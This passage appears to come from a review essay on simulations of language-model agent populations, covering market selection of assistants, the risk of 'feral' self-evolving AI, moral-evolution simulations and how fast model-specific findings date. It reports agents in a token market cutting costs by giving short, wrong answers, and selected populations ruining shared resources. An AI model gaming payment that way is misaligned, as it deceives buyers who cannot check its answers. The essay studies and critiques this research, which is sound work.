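In the token market, agents saved money by giving short, wrong answers. Boudry and Friederich could reply that a sensible buyer would also penalize wrong answers, which worked in the accuracy market. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields buyers can't check the answers or don't bother to. The wrong answers in the token market didn't require an agent to pursue its own interest or escape human control.

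Willis and colleagues' simulation shows another weakness of domestication. Human control over copying is not enough to protect a group if the people in control each look after their own interests. In the simulation, users choose their assistants deliberately and no assistant reproduces by itself, but the users' choices still produce a population that ruins shared resources in large groups. Boudry and Friederich recognize that competition between companies can also have results nobody intended.

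The simulations provide almost no evidence on how soon a feral population could arise. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess what a model can do and also use measurable thresholds to judge whether the whole system around it has become able to evolve. Simulations could help set these thresholds by showing, for instance, how accurately agents must copy a prompt for selection to have a lasting effect.

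### Can simulated societies explain human morality?

Zhou and colleagues aim instead to explain how human morality evolved. They argue that older models reduce people to fixed strategies, while their simulated hunter-gatherers can remember, communicate and misjudge each other. They acknowledge that each agent follows the moral type in its instructions, but they study which type survives, and the prompt doesn't specify that.

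Simulations with language model agents risk being circular, because the models learn from human writing, which includes moral philosophy, stories about selfish and generous people, and the theories of evolution that the simulations are supposed to test. When the agents behave as those theories predict, they may do so because the theories are right or because the models learned them.

The survival counts depend on the rules for food, injury and reproduction, so they aren't simply copied from the training data. But they also depend on how a model portrays each type of person. For example, Zhou and colleagues treat the killings among selfish agents as a pattern that emerges once agents can reason about one another, but the killings could just as well come from the way people write about selfish characters.

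Their checks don't settle the matter. When they had GPT-5 guess each agent's moral type from its behaviour, it was right 89% of the time. This shows that the agents followed their instructions in a recognizable way, but GPT-5 also learned from human writing what selfish or reciprocal behaviour looks like, as did the two other models they used to repeat the baseline runs.

A useful test would be to replace the language models with simple programs that follow the four moral rules in the same simulated world. If the same types survived, the design of the simulated world would explain the result. Otherwise, the difference would come from the language models, and the researchers would need evidence from real people to show that the models' contribution is realistic.

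The simulation also can't explain how morality began, because the agents start with their moral types and children inherit them unchanged. It can only suggest which of these types might last, and even on that question Zhou and colleagues sometimes go beyond their results. They write that selfish agents may outcompete moral ones when communication is too costly, but in their runs with less communication, selfish agents survived less often than reciprocal or universal ones.

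Circularity matters less for Vallinder and Hughes, who study AI agents for their own sake and don't use them as stand-ins for people.

### How quickly the findings date

A finding about a particular model can become outdated within months. Developers have already replaced all three models from the donor game, and a new version can reverse a ranking, as happened with OpenAI's and Google's small models in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma.

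Researchers can repeat an experiment exactly only while the model remains available. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Anthropic promises to keep the model behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 unchanged for as long as the company offers it. After that, others can rerun the published code on a successor, but a different result may be due to the new model rather than a mistake in the original experiment.

Findings that depend mainly on the rules of a game last longer than findings about a particular model. In the public goods game, each member's return on its own contribution shrinks as the group grows, whichever model is playing. By contrast, the share of users that ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies applies only to that model and the rivals it faced.

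New releases also interrupt the process the simulations describe. Willis and colleagues kept the same three models for 2,000 generations. If users compared assistants every week and new models arrived every six months, only 26 generations would pass between releases. By then, the better type in the earlier example would have grown from 50% to about 79% of users, and the new models would change the payoffs before the population settled.
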